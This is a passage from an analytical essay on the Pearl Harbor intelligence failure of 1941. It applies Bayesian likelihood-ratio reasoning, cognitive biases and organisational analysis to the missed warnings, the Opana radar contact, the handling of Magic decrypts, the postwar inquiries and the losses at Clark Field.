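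Rochefort and Layton testified that they had thought Japan might be holding its carriers back for the decisive battle. But Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet, had abandoned that plan in January 1941 and proposed that the carriers strike first, at Pearl Harbor. In April the navy put all eight of its carriers, including those still fitting out, into the First Air Fleet, which gave one commander nearly 400 strike aircraft. American naval intelligence missed the change of strategy altogether and did not grasp the reorganisation.

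A long record without exceptions cannot justify near-certainty that the next case will be the same. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of thumb puts the chance of a first exception after *n* cases without one at 1 in *n* + 2. After ten manoeuvres in which the carriers stayed at home, that is 1 in 12, or about 8%. The rule also assumes that nothing has changed, but the commander, the strategy and the organisation had all changed since the record began.

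Still, the old prior was easy to defend for most of 1941. The Naval General Staff in Tokyo opposed Yamamoto's plan until September, when war games that included two new carriers indicated a good chance of success. Even an American spy on that staff would have heard all summer that the navy's planners opposed the attack.

The Japanese carrier force was also changing fast. Farley's *Moving Targets and Intelligence Failure* summarises research by Jonathan Parshall and Michael Wenger, who found that the force had 50% more flight decks in December than when it began exercising together that summer. It could also sail much further and coordinate far larger groups of aircraft. American officers thought of carriers as ships that operated alone, scouting for the battle line. The best recent example of a carrier raid, the British attack on the Italian base at Taranto in November 1940, had used only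 one carrier.

The expectation based on Japan's old manoeuvres is harder to defend in November. On the 3rd, Hypo came across the "1st Air Fleet" and judged that it ranked high in Japanese naval aviation, a sign that the carriers were no longer organised in the way it had studied. Analysts should then have trusted the old manoeuvres less, but according to Hanyok, American naval intelligence went on treating Japan's plans as defensive.

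### Taking silence as a sign of port

An analyst with a favoured hypothesis tends to ask only whether each new item fits it. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer compares such a hypothesis to a filter because analysts look for what it leads them to expect and overlook the rest.

ONI took the carriers' silence to mean that they were in port. Silence was likely in port but, as calculated above, just as likely on the open Pacific. Blum and Paté-Cornell conclude that ONI did not consider the other possibilities enough. They attribute this to what Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called "availability bias" in 1974, and add that it is now popularly known as "confirmation bias".

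Availability bias is judging how probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Confirmation bias is seeking out evidence for a belief one already holds, or giving it more weight than evidence against the belief. An officer who thinks a silent carrier is probably in port because he remembers several that were is relying on availability. If he then accepts every bearing that points to Japan and doubts every one that doesn't, he is showing confirmation bias. He should correct for the first by counting all the past cases, including those he has forgotten, and for the second by asking how probable each new piece of evidence would be if his belief were wrong.

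Layton did better than ONI on this point. He asked what he would see if the carriers were at sea and silent, which was the right kind of question. His answer was that Tokyo would still be addressing messages to them, but he had two reasons to distrust that answer.

The carriers' absence from the radio traffic was weaker evidence that they were inactive than Layton thought, partly because of a change of procedure on 5 November. After that date, a message to a carrier at sea would often not have shown whom it was for. The absence was still some evidence, since Hypo could still follow the commander of the Second Fleet after the change.

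The other was the precedent of July 1941, which he misremembered. According to Hanyok, when *Hiryu* and *Soryu* sailed towards Formosa that month, another carrier division was to receive their messages for them. (Hanyok notes that another account dates the incident to January.) So the Japanese navy had already planned an operation in which two carriers would not appear as addressees.

However, none of the seven earlier periods of uncertainty that Kimmel counted had ended in an attack on the United States, and Cast's false bearings also pointed to Japanese home waters. Hanyok adds that officers discussed the fact that Japan had never attempted radio silence on this scale, but did not work out what it might imply.

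### When "no attack" changes its meaning

Zlotnick describes how an analyst can explain away a striking piece of evidence without breaking any rule. This can happen when a catch-all hypothesis covers several quite different situations. In his example, a large country threatens a small neighbour and finally invades. Before the invasion, "no invasion" covers two possibilities, because the large country may apply extreme pressure without going to war, or do neither.

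Suppose, using invented figures, that reports of troops moving to the border have a 90% chance of appearing if an invasion is coming, 85% if the large country only wants to apply pressure, and 5% if it wants neither. How strongly the reports point to invasion depends on how the analyst splits the probability of no invasion between the other two cases.

If pressure accounts for 30% of the "no invasion" cases, the chance of seeing troop movements without an invasion is 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 29%. The likelihood ratio in favor of an invasion is then 0.90 divided by 0.29, about 3.1. If months of threats and military alerts have raised the share of pressure to 95%, the chance is 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 81%, and the ratio falls to about 1.1. Troop movements that would have been good evidence of an invasion early in the crisis therefore provide almost no evidence near its climax.

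This reasoning is correct if the analyst has also updated on the threats. The table follows one analyst through the crisis, assuming the threats and alerts were 45 times more likely under invasion or pressure than under neither.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After the threats and alerts | After the troop movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | 10% | 26% | 28% |
| Pressure only | 27% | 70% | 72% |
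| Neither | 63% | 4% | 0.2% |

The threats nearly ruled out a calm outcome, which raised the probability of invasion from 10% to 26%. The troop movements added little because they hardly distinguish invasion from pressure. No amount of evidence that is equally likely under both can raise this analyst's estimate of invasion above 27%, because it leaves the odds of invasion to pressure at 10 to 27.

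An analyst can mistakenly keep the same probability for "no invasion" after changing what he means by it. He may start out 90% sure that nothing will happen, and months later be 90% sure that the large country is bluffing. He feels consistent because the figure is the same, but it should have dropped to 74%. Each new report then seems to fit what he already believes, and he never notices that the calm he first expected has become almost impossible.

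Kimmel's reading of the code-burning orders as a precaution follows the same pattern. The explanation was reasonable, and it made the orders weak evidence about Hawaii in particular. But it was a precaution taken by a country about to start a war that might involve the United States, so an officer who accepted the explanation should also have given up most of his remaining belief that peace would last.

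The other signs from the last week were no better at distinguishing between the possible targets. Zlotnick writes that experienced analysts know how little evidence helps to distinguish between possibilities near the peak of a crisis, and that they tend to look back with regret at items whose significance became clear only afterwards. Heuer similarly writes that many of the signs on official warning lists fit a bluff as well as an attack.

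### The rumour from Tokyo

Analysts' prior beliefs can also distort their judgement of whether a report is true. On 27 January 1941 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, telegraphed the State Department about a rumour that Japan's forces planned a surprise mass attack on Pearl Harbor in case of "trouble" with the United States (Grew, 1941, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). The Peruvian minister had told one of Grew's staff that he had heard this from many quarters, including a Japanese one, and was passing it on for that reason "although the plan seemed fantastic".

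The Navy forwarded the message to the commander of the Pacific Fleet five days later. McCollum, of ONI's Far East section, had dictated the covering letter, *Rumored Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor* (Office of the Chief of Naval Operations, 1941). He wrote that Naval Intelligence "places no credence in these rumors" and that, judging by the known positions and use of Japanese forces, no move against Pearl Harbor appeared imminent "or planned for in the foreseeable future".

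Zlotnick thought that reports of doubtful accuracy were perhaps the hardest evidence to handle. Up to a point, an analyst should doubt a report because its content is unlikely. Suppose McCollum had put the chance that such a plan existed at 1%, and thought the embassy would hear a rumour like this 20% of the time if the plan existed and 4% of the time if it didn't. The likelihood ratio would be 5, and the rumour would raise the probability of the plan to just under 5%. McCollum would have been right to think the plan probably didn't exist.

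Even a report that is probably false can be useful evidence. An analyst who discards the rumour goes back to an estimate of 1%, which affects how he judges the next report. If Tokyo's request for ship positions by area also had a likelihood ratio of 5, it would raise the estimate to about 20% for an analyst who had kept the rumour, but to only about 5% for one who had discarded it. An analyst who discards each report because it is unconvincing by itself can never learn from a series of them.

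The strongest defence of McCollum is that a ratio of 5 may be too high. Grew's reports from "many quarters" all reached him through one minister and may have repeated a single story. The rumour was also wrong that Japan would use all its forces against Pearl Harbor, since the real plan sent most of them elsewhere. Neither document contains evidence that anyone in the chain knew of Yamamoto's proposal, which was then only weeks old. If the ratio was 1.5, keeping the rumour would have made little difference.

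McCollum's second sentence is harder to defend because it uses evidence suited to one question to answer another. Ship positions can show that no attack is imminent, and he was right about that. But they are almost no help in judging whether an officer has begun planning an attack for later in the year, because planning at that stage doesn't involve moving ships.

### Opana

Herbert Simon's term "satisficing" means accepting the first answer that seems good enough instead of comparing all the candidates. Heuer suspected that most intelligence analysis worked this way. The clearest case at Pearl Harbor occurred less than an hour before the attack, when a man who was not an analyst reasoned this way.

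The Army had a mobile radar set at Opana, near the northern tip of Oahu. On Sundays its crew worked from 4 to 7 a.m. On 7 December Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott kept the set running after seven because the truck taking them to breakfast was late. At about 7:02 an echo appeared, so large that Lockard thought the equipment was faulty. In the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard, Signal Corps, United States Army*, he recalled picking it up at 136 miles and calling the information centre when it was at 132. It was the largest group he had ever seen on the screen.

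The radar plotters at the centre had left for breakfast. The switchboard operator went to look for someone and found Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot on his second shift there. Lockard asked to speak to him and described the direction, distance and apparent size of the contact. Tyler replied, by his own account in the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army*, "Well, don't worry about it." He recalled the call coming at about 7:20, while Lockard remembered it as a few minutes after seven.

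Tyler had a good reason to expect friendly aircraft. According to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*, a friend in the bomber force had told him that an Oahu radio station played Hawaiian music nonstop to guide bombers flying in from the mainland, and Tyler had heard the station on his way to work. He correctly inferred that bombers were coming, and the National Park Service's *Remembering Pearl Harbor* recounts that twelve B-17s were due that morning. But the first Japanese wave had 183 aircraft, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

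The B-17s explained why aircraft might be approaching, but not why the echo was so large or why it came from the north. Tyler told the commission that he had thought the aircraft were off course, or perhaps "working out some problem". He stretched his explanation to cover the details that did not fit, although those details could have helped him distinguish a friendly flight from an attack.

Suppose an echo as large as the one reported to Tyler, from the same direction, would appear on one in a hundred mornings when friendly bombers were due and on half of all mornings when an attack was under way. The likelihood ratio is then 50. If Tyler thought the chance of an attack on any one morning was 1 in 10,000, the echo should have raised it only to about 1 in 200, so his answer was a fair statement of what was probable.

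Blum and Paté-Cornell's analyst started from a higher prior, putting the chance of an attack on Oahu at 2.5% over the next seven days, or about 0.36% a day. With that prior, the same echo raises the probability of an attack to about 15%. Nobody had given Tyler any such figure, so his apparent carelessness came largely from a prior that others had set for him.

Even if the chance of an attack was only 1 in 200, Tyler might have telephoned a superior, since a call would have taken almost no effort. The case for excusing him rests on his situation. He told the commission that he had seen the plotting board in use only once before, had very little idea what his duties were, and thought the morning was a practice run. No controller was on duty to direct fighters. Lockard testified that his station normally tracked patrols, airliners and training flights, so contacts were routine. Tyler also said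 that no aircraft stood ready to take off. A correct guess would have given the defenders thirty to fifty minutes of warning, but they had little ready to use in that time.

### The unfamiliar and the improbable

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied strategy, wrote in the foreword to Wohlstetter's book that few governments had ever been more expectant than the American government in 1941, but "We just expected wrong" (quoted in SKMurphy, 2018). He blamed a tendency to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". He argued that planners find a possibility strange because they have not considered it seriously, judge it improbable because it is strange, and then see no need to consider it because it is improbable.

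The first step in this loop resembles availability bias, since people cannot recall examples of an attack that has never happened. The loop continues because a planner who never works out how Japan might reach Hawaii doesn't discover that Japanese ships could refuel at sea, which would make the attack seem less strange. The Army's lists of Japanese objectives and moves, which left out Hawaii, fit this pattern.

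Yet the idea of a raid on Hawaii was familiar to some people. Martin and Bellinger had described one in detail, the rumour Grew reported had named Pearl Harbor, and Kimmel had joked, or worried, about carriers off Diamond Head. Schelling's diagnosis fits the planners in Washington who listed Japan's possible next moves better than it fits the officers in Hawaii, who had imagined the attack and then stopped treating it as a live possibility.

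Schelling also made an argument about conditional probability. He conceded that an attack on Pearl Harbor was a long shot for Japan, but so was any war with the United States, and once Japan had decided on war, the attack hardly seemed reckless. Suppose that in early 1941 an officer put the chance of war that year at 10%, and the chance that a war would open with a strike on Hawaii at 10%. That made the chance of such a strike 1%, which he might remember simply as "improbable". If by 27 November he thought war was 80% likely, he could have raised his estimate of a strike to 8% by redoing the multiplication, without any new evidence about Hawaii.

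Schelling's remark that "a fine deterrent can make a superb target" applies to the second of those 10% figures. The United States kept its fleet in Hawaii partly to discourage Japan from moving south. The more the fleet threatened such a move, the more Japan stood to gain by destroying it first. An analyst who saw the fleet only as a reason for Japan to hold back would have set that figure too low.

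Treating the attack as unlikely was still reasonable, because Japan's own naval staff had resisted the idea for months. Schelling admitted that busy officials cannot plan for every danger and have to focus on a few vivid ones. But even an unlikely attack can justify precautions. American Heritage's *Congress Is Trying to Legislate the History of What Happened* quotes a 1995 Pentagon review, which found that Kimmel and Short had enough intelligence to justify "a higher level of vigilance than they chose to maintain". That criticism would stand even if they had judged the probability correctly, because it concerns how they responded to a small risk.

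### Did the wish to agree cause the errors?

All the errors so far can occur in one person's head. The psychologist Irving Janis proposed a social cause, "groupthink". He argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives and keep their doubts to themselves. In his 1972 book, he gave the unpreparedness at Pearl Harbor as an example, along with the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalations in Korea and Vietnam. He contrasted these with the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, where he thought groups had reasoned well.

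Esser's *Alive and Well after 25 Years* reviews the research that followed. Janis had named four conditions that lead to groupthink: cohesion, insulation from outsiders, a leader who is not impartial and a lack of methodical procedure. He also listed eight symptoms. But he used the same historical narratives to develop the theory and to illustrate it, so they cannot serve as an independent test. The idea still won broad acceptance quickly, according to an article in The Psychologist.

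Later evidence has weakened two of Janis's other cases. *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* concludes that much of the evidence from declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs does not support his account of those decisions. His account of Pearl Harbor has to be tested separately, against the officers' own exchanges.

Those exchanges fit Janis's theory of groupthink poorly. The officers who judged that the large carriers were in home waters worked in Manila, Honolulu and Washington, under different commanders, and could hardly have felt the pressure of one close group. Hypo disagreed openly with Cast, and Turner's office with ONI, about whether there were carriers in the Mandates. Kimmel behaved unlike the leader Janis described when he ordered the two radio units to compare their conclusions, and when he asked Layton whether the carriers could be off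 Diamond Head.

Rochefort's testimony is the best evidence for Janis's groupthink explanation. He recalled unease over the missing carrier traffic, but neither he nor Layton had questioned an intercept or a bearing in writing. Officers who felt uneasy and didn't write it down might have been censoring themselves, as Janis would predict. But Rochefort testified in 1944, when he knew what the silence had meant, and Hypo had told Kimmel plainly on 2 December that the traffic was missing.

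Hypo and ONI both relied heavily on Cast's bearings, all three offices knew the same history of Japanese manoeuvres, and each could read the others' conclusions. This shared information explains their agreement more simply than a wish to agree does. Kimmel could easily have mistaken that agreement for three separate confirmations, although much of it rested on the same few transmissions.

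## How did the organisation keep evidence from changing the estimate?

The American offices agreed about the carriers largely because they relied on the same few transmissions. Each also held evidence that the others never saw. An organisation whose evidence is scattered like this can reach a bad estimate even if everyone in it reasons well.

### Three correct estimates, one wrong conclusion

Splitting evidence among offices can keep all of them from expecting an attack, even if each office updates correctly on what it sees. Suppose the probability of an attack on a base is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, before any reports arrive. Three independent reports then come in, each three times as probable if an attack is coming as if it is not. Someone who sees all three multiplies the odds by 27 and gets 27 to 19, or about 59%. If each report goes to a different office, each office multiplies the odds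 by 3 and gets 3 to 19, or about 14%.

Comparing conclusions may not help, because three officials who all say "14%" will probably settle on 14%. They need to compare their evidence, or at least work out the likelihood ratio behind each estimate, which requires knowing the prior each office started from.

The three offices also need to know whether they have different pieces of evidence. If a single agent's report reached all three through separate channels, the group's estimate should also be 14%, and an official who counts the report three times wrongly gets 59%. A chief who hears only the three estimates cannot tell whether they are based on the same report or on different evidence.

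The loss is greater when pieces of evidence mean something only in combination. In the flag exercise that Blunt and colleagues imagined, if one lookout could see only colours and another only shapes, neither would ever have anything to report.

### Who could read Magic

Magic, the decrypted Japanese diplomatic traffic, went to the President, the secretaries of state, war and the navy, and a few senior officers. Couriers brought the messages and took them away, so a reader who wanted to compare a message with one from the month before had to rely on memory.

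Congress's postwar inquiry thought this secrecy had gone too far. The Central Intelligence Group's *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a memorandum by the CIA's predecessor that reprints many of the inquiry's findings, gives examples. General Hayes Kroner, who ran the intelligence branch of the Army's intelligence division, never saw Magic, although one of his subordinates delivered it to other people. In February 1941 Tokyo sent its Washington embassy a detailed outline of the espionage information it wanted from the United States, but nobody told the FBI, which was responsible for catching spies. The inquiry also could not establish who had read any particular message, because readers did not initial them.

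Kimmel and Short received very little of this material. Parker writes that after July 1941 Washington's policy was to send no Magic to the commanders in Hawaii or the Philippines. The Navy made exceptions, such as the news in December that Japanese missions were destroying their codes. The Army sent Short nothing from the decrypts because it thought its own codes were less secure than the Navy's. General Sherman Miles, the head of Army intelligence, believed the Navy would pass such information to Short.

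The Navy's leaders were also mistaken about what Kimmel received. Stark and Turner both testified that they had thought he was getting Magic, but in more than six months neither made sure. In February Kimmel had asked Stark to settle whether ONI or the operations staff was responsible for keeping him informed, "so that there will be no misunderstanding". Stark replied that ONI was fully aware of its duty.

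The units in the Pacific did not all have the same access to Japanese diplomatic messages. According to *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, part of a 1945 Navy inquiry, Cast could read some of them for local use, but none of what it learned went to Pearl Harbor. Hypo had orders to concentrate on Japanese naval systems and decrypted no diplomatic traffic. *Was MAGIC Withheld from Kimmel and Short and, If So, Why?* quotes the historian Professor Ferrell, who asked why the British and General Douglas MacArthur, the Army commander in the Philippines, had received decoding machines when the commanders at Pearl Harbor had not.

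Washington kept the decoded messages secret because Japan would have changed its codes if it had learned that the Americans were reading them. Paraphrasing the messages would have protected the source nearly as well as withholding them. The congressional committee accepted that Washington could reasonably decline to send everything, but thought it should have sent estimates drawn from the messages.

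It is less certain that Magic would have changed the estimate in Hawaii. Kimmel and Short both testified that it would have changed their estimate completely. Parker thinks the messages would not have particularly helped Kimmel, except by confirming Japan's hostility and showing which places interested Japanese intelligence. The second exception was important, because one of those places was Kimmel's own harbour. Most of Magic showed only that war was near, which Stark had already told him. Tokyo's request for ship positions by area was one of the few items that pointed to Oahu rather than other targets, and Kimmel had more reason than any other commander to think hard about it.

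### ONI against War Plans

Kimmel's question in February touched on a dispute inside the Navy Department over who should judge what foreign navies meant to do. ONI collected information about those navies, and its officers thought they should make these judgments too. Turner held that this was the planners' work, and in the spring of 1941 he got his way. ONI went on reporting where Japanese ships were and what Japan was doing, and left the predictions to the War Plans Division.

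Turner had a case for this arrangement, because planners know what a fleet can do and what American moves might provoke, and a commander at sea doesn't want two contradictory forecasts from one headquarters. It also resembles forensic work, where an expert supplies the likelihood ratio and someone else supplies the prior. But ONI sent Turner statements such as "all six carriers are at Kure or on Kyushu" rather than likelihood ratios, and didn't indicate how likely the same evidence would have been if the carriers had been somewhere else.

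The committee also found that nobody kept McCollum or Admiral Theodore Wilkinson, the director of ONI, properly informed about the dispatches that War Plans sent to the Pacific. It called relations between the two divisions "wholly unsatisfactory" and thought War Plans too eager to guard its prerogatives. On 1 December, McCollum placed all the strike force's carriers in home waters, while Turner's summary put three carriers in the Mandates. The Navy had no regular procedure for making the two offices compare their reasons.

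In the first days of December McCollum drafted another warning for the fleets, but the Navy never sent it. Turner struck out much of the draft and showed him the dispatches already sent on 24 and 27 November. McCollum later testified that he could not imagine anything plainer than the words "war warning", but that he still wanted his own message to go.

### Warnings that pass through several hands

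McCollum's draft had to get past Wilkinson and Turner before it could reach Kimmel. In a 2004 study of organisational warning systems, Lakats and Paté-Cornell model how a signal passes through a chain of people before anyone can act on it. Each person applies a threshold and either passes the signal on or stops it. Stricter thresholds produce fewer false alerts but more missed ones, so the best settings depend on how much harm each kind of error does.

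As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose a warning must pass three reviewers, each of whom lets through 80% of the warnings that precede a real attack and 20% of those that don't. If they judge independently, 51% of the true warnings reach the commander and only 0.8% of the false ones. A warning that gets through has a likelihood ratio of 64, so he should take it very seriously, but nearly half of the true warnings never reach him.

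The commander also has to interpret silence. If an attack is coming, he hears nothing 49% of the time, and if it isn't, he hears nothing 99% of the time. Silence therefore roughly halves the odds of an attack, so a commander who began at 5% should still be at about 2.5%. Silence would prove that no attack was coming only if the reviewers never missed one.

The reviewers may not judge independently, however. Suppose an analyst starts from 5%, weighs an item of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, and reports 14%. His reviewer also thinks attacks on this base are rare and lowers the figure for that reason, although the 14% already allows for the rarity. If the reviewer applies the same prior again, the odds fall from 3:19 to 3:361, or less than 1%. Each further reviewer who does this counts the same opinion again, so the estimate for an unusual hypothesis falls at every review even if nobody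 has evidence against it.

Passing a warning through several layers also takes time. On the morning of 7 December American codebreakers read an instruction to the Japanese ambassadors to deliver Tokyo's final reply at 1 p.m. Washington time, which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. Stark hesitated to pass this to the Pacific because he thought the commanders there were already alert, and he did not want to confuse them. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, wrote a warning. The Army's message centre could not reach Hawaii by radio, so the officer in charge sent the message by commercial telegraph without telling Marshall, and Short received it after the attack.

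### Alternate days and weekly mail

The Navy decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages from odd-numbered dates, and the Army decrypted those from even-numbered dates. Parker traces this arrangement to competition between the two services for attention in Roosevelt's administration.

The division of work between the Army and Navy could split a series of related messages, as it did with those about Pearl Harbor. The Army was responsible for Tokyo's request of 24 September, the Navy for its instruction of 15 November to report twice a week, and the Army again for the question about torpedo nets sent on 2 December. No single group of translators therefore handled the whole series as part of its routine work. Because the services exchanged their translations, this division probably did less harm than the backlog that delayed the question about the nets.

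Work on naval messages was divided by task. Hypo and Cast studied the call signs and addresses, while Washington, which had no section for traffic analysis until early 1942, did most of the work on the codes. The intercepts and most of the reports crossed the Pacific by mail, and Parker found that some of the material was more than a month old when Washington used it. In July the Navy began setting up a small group in Washington to exchange secret messages with the units by radio, but by December it consisted of two reserve ensigns with no training in communications.

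Commanders also gave traffic analysis little weight. Parker writes that in the second half of 1941 they treated it "more as an elaborate rumor than trustworthy intelligence". Some discount was sensible, since the method had put *Akagi* at both Sasebo and Kure within two days on the same bearing. But doubt about a source should only move its likelihood ratio closer to 1, so its reports should still change the estimate. Hypo was right about the build-up in the south, and Layton and Kimmel accepted that. They seem to have used traffic analysis where it agreed with other evidence, but had no settled way to use it where it stood alone.

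### Two commanders at one base

Short's mission was to protect the fleet, and Kimmel's was to prepare it for offensive war. The Navy had taken over long-range air searches from the Army early in 1941. When Marshall's message of 27 November ordered Short to undertake reconnaissance, Short assumed that someone in Washington had worded it badly and that the Navy was searching anyway. Dorn (1995), in *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short*, a Pentagon review of the two men's treatment, found that Kimmel was flying no long-range searches from Oahu. Kimmel assumed that the Army had alerted its radar, fighters and anti-aircraft guns, but the fighters were on four hours' notice.

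Kimmel and Short got on well, but each felt it improper to ask about the other's professional business. Short's reply to Marshall described precautions against sabotage but did not mention reconnaissance, and nobody in the War Department followed up.

Information also failed to reach officers who needed it. Bellinger commanded the Navy's patrol planes and had co-written the March estimate, which said that searches would depend on timely intelligence, but Kimmel did not make sure that he knew of the war warning. The estimate had also said that a lone submarine attack might mean a carrier was near. When the Navy sank a Japanese submarine outside the harbour at about 6:30 a.m. on 7 December, it failed to tell Short, according to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*.

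| Evidence | Who had it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo's requests for ship positions in Pearl Harbor | Readers of Magic in Washington | Kimmel, Short |
| War warning of 27 November | Kimmel, Short | Bellinger |
| New call signs and missing carriers | Kimmel | Short |
| Orders to Japanese missions to destroy codes | Washington, Kimmel | Short, at least directly; his staff heard of it from Navy sources |
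| Telephone call from Japan about aircraft, searchlights and ships | FBI, Short, naval intelligence officers in Hawaii | Kimmel |
| Submarine sunk off Pearl Harbor | Navy | Short |
| Radar track of the incoming aircraft | Army | Kimmel, for two days |

The clearest loss was the news that codes were being burned. Kimmel testified that he had not thought it "of any vital importance". Short said it would have affected him more than anything else and led him to order a more serious alert. Short's claim is hard to check because his assistant intelligence officer had learned of the burning from Navy sources on about 3 December, and the FBI had told the same officer of similar activity at the consulate in Honolulu. The inquiry heard evidence that this reached Short.

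Commanders did not necessarily use the information they had. On the evening of 6 December an assistant intelligence officer showed Short the FBI's transcript of a telephone call in which someone in Japan had asked a member of the Mori family in Honolulu about flights, searchlights and ships in the harbour. An FBI agent thought the call had military implications for Pearl Harbor. Short and his intelligence chief suggested that the assistant officer was perhaps "too intelligence conscious".

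Pooling all this evidence would have raised the estimate for Oahu without making it certain. Blum and Paté-Cornell put the probability that Oahu was the target at about 6%. If the consular messages together had a likelihood ratio of 3 and the telephone call a ratio of 2, the odds would rise sixfold and the probability to about 28%. Those ratios are guesses, and the call and the consular messages may reflect the same general Japanese curiosity about the fleet, in which case the call adds little. The missing carriers and the burnt codes would have raised the estimate less than one might expect, because they fitted an attack on Manila or Singapore about as well. A staff with all this evidence could still have thought the Philippines the likelier target, but could hardly have justified preparing only for sabotage.

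### Alerts that came to nothing

In June 1940 Marshall put the Army in Hawaii on alert for a possible raid from across the Pacific. No raid came, and the Army stood its men down over the following weeks.

After the Japanese cabinet fell in October 1941, Stark sent Kimmel a dispatch telling him to make preparatory deployments. Kimmel sent twelve patrol planes to Midway and submarines to Wake, and put some of his ships on twelve hours' notice. But the day after the dispatch, Stark wrote to him privately, "Personally, I do not believe the Japanese are going to sail into us", and added that he had toned down his staff's draft of the dispatch. When the next warnings arrived, Kimmel had reason to wonder how much of each one Stark believed.

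False alerts should make people trust warnings less, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much less. Suppose an officer initially thinks that Washington would send a warning in 90% of the weeks just before an attack and in 3% of other weeks. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 30, meaning that it multiplies the odds of an attack by 30. After a year in which one week in ten brought a warning but no attack, he should raise the 3% to about 10%, which lowers the ratio to 9. The next warning should still make him multiply the odds of an attack by nine.

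That calculation also treats all warnings alike. An officer who grouped November's "war warning" with October's talk of a possible attack ignored the difference in wording, which was the most informative thing about the later message.

### What the inquiries concluded

The government held nine investigations between 1941 and 1946. According to Dorn's summary, the most relevant ones moved some of the blame from Hawaii to Washington.

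| Inquiry | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Navy Secretary Frank Knox, December 1941 | Neither service was ready for an air attack; Hawaii had not seen the decrypts that hinted at a surprise move |
| Roberts Commission, December 1941 to January 1942 | Kimmel and Short committed a "dereliction of duty" by not consulting each other about the warnings |
| Navy Court of Inquiry, 1944 | No serious blame for anyone in the Navy; Admiral Ernest King, the new Chief of Naval Operations, disagreed and faulted both Stark and Kimmel |
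| Army Pearl Harbor Board, 1944 | Criticism of the secretary of state, Marshall, the Army's chief war planner and Short |
| Joint Committee of Congress, 1945–46 | Errors of judgment in Hawaii; failures by the intelligence and war plans divisions in Washington |

Even the Navy court, for all its mildness, held that Stark had not given Kimmel all the information he had, as Time reported.

The Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) examined the organisation in the most detail. Its report lists twenty-five deficiencies as maxims for future officials, including that officers must never assume their subordinates are alert and that friendship between commanders is no substitute for liaison. The committee thought the Navy Department had assumed too much about Japan's orders to destroy codes, which nearly every Army and Navy witness said meant war. The department assumed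 Kimmel would see this and sent him only the bare facts, but he took the orders to be a precaution. The committee concluded that commanders should receive crucial intelligence together with the best estimate of what it means.

It also held that the intelligence and war plans divisions of both departments had not thought carefully about Tokyo's messages on ships in Pearl Harbor, and should have sent them to Hawaii. It thought neither department treated intelligence as a profession, since officers passed through it as "just another tour of duty". It recommended completely integrating Army and Navy intelligence, with officers who would stay long enough to learn the work. Congress adopted part of this programme in 1947, when it created the Central Intelligence Agency.

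But the committee only partly accepted witnesses' argument that poor coordination, rather than any individual's mistakes, had made the disaster possible. It reasoned that no system could make up for a lack of alertness and imagination. It placed the direct responsibility on the Army and Navy commands in Hawaii, which had enough information and equipment to have greatly reduced the damage.

Two of the ten members, Senators Owen Brewster and Homer Ferguson, refused to sign the majority report, calling its conclusions "illogical" and the record "far from complete". According to the Star-Advertiser, their minority report faulted President Roosevelt and Stark, among others. The senators agreed that the command in Hawaii deserved criticism for concluding that the islands were not in danger, and disagreed with the majority mainly about who was to blame. The Central Intelligence Group judged that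 the minority report did not materially change the majority's account of how intelligence had worked. The senators did, however, leave open whether Short had known that the Japanese were burning codes.

Robert Piacine, an Air Force intelligence officer, used much the same record in *Pearl Harbor*, a 1997 study, to reject the phrase "failure of intelligence" and blame command relationships and leadership instead. He argued that leaders had been told enough to expect war at about the right date, and that senior officers in the Navy Department had turned down requests from the intelligence staff to send more information to Hawaii. His argument is persuasive about when war would come but less so about where, since the leaders he criticises had been given few signs that singled out Oahu.

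### Clark Field

The Philippines help test how much a better estimate would have helped. Washington had named the islands as a possible target in both November warnings, and Cast, the Navy's codebreaking station there, could read Japanese diplomatic traffic. MacArthur learned of the attack on Pearl Harbor before dawn on 8 December, Manila time. About nine hours later, shortly after noon, Japanese aircraft from Formosa found American bombers and fighters on the ground at Clark Field, north of Manila. They destroyed about half the heavy bombers in the islands and dozens of fighters.

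By then nobody in Manila could doubt that the war had begun, or that the Philippines were a likely target. The organisation's failure to pool evidence cannot explain losses on that scale, so the cause must lie in what happened between the estimate and the response.

General Lewis Brereton, who commanded the air force, said that he asked at about 5 a.m. to bomb the Japanese airfields on Formosa, and that MacArthur's chief of staff, General Richard Sutherland, made him wait until late morning. MacArthur said after the war that he had never heard of the proposal, and that a raid without fighter escort would have been suicidal. If Brereton was right, the delay came from having to go through Sutherland, one more layer between a judgment and a decision.

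Another account stresses communications. A radar station at Iba, on the coast, detected the approaching aircraft, but the warnings either failed to reach Clark or did not lead to an order to take off in time. This resembles Opana, except that the officers who received the Iba reports were expecting an enemy.

Chance also played a part. Most of the bombers had taken off that morning to avoid being caught on the ground, but had since landed to refuel and load bombs. Fog on Formosa had delayed the Japanese by hours, and an earlier attack might have met a different response. American officers had also doubted that fighters could fly from Formosa to Clark and back, so they expected a weaker attack.

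These accounts are compatible, and the record does not show how much each factor contributed. Few people tried to find out at the time. No board investigated Clark Field as boards had investigated Pearl Harbor, and the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack gave the Philippine attack less than a page.

The Navy in the Philippines did better that day. Hart had already acted on the forecast by sending many of his ships south, and Parker counts the Navy's losses as one gunboat and two patrol aircraft. The comparison somewhat overstates Hart's success, because ships can leave a threatened harbour for weeks, whereas bombers have to land within hours. Japanese bombers wrecked his base at Cavite two days later, but the ships he had sent south escaped that attack.

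## Do trained analysts misjudge evidence in controlled tests?

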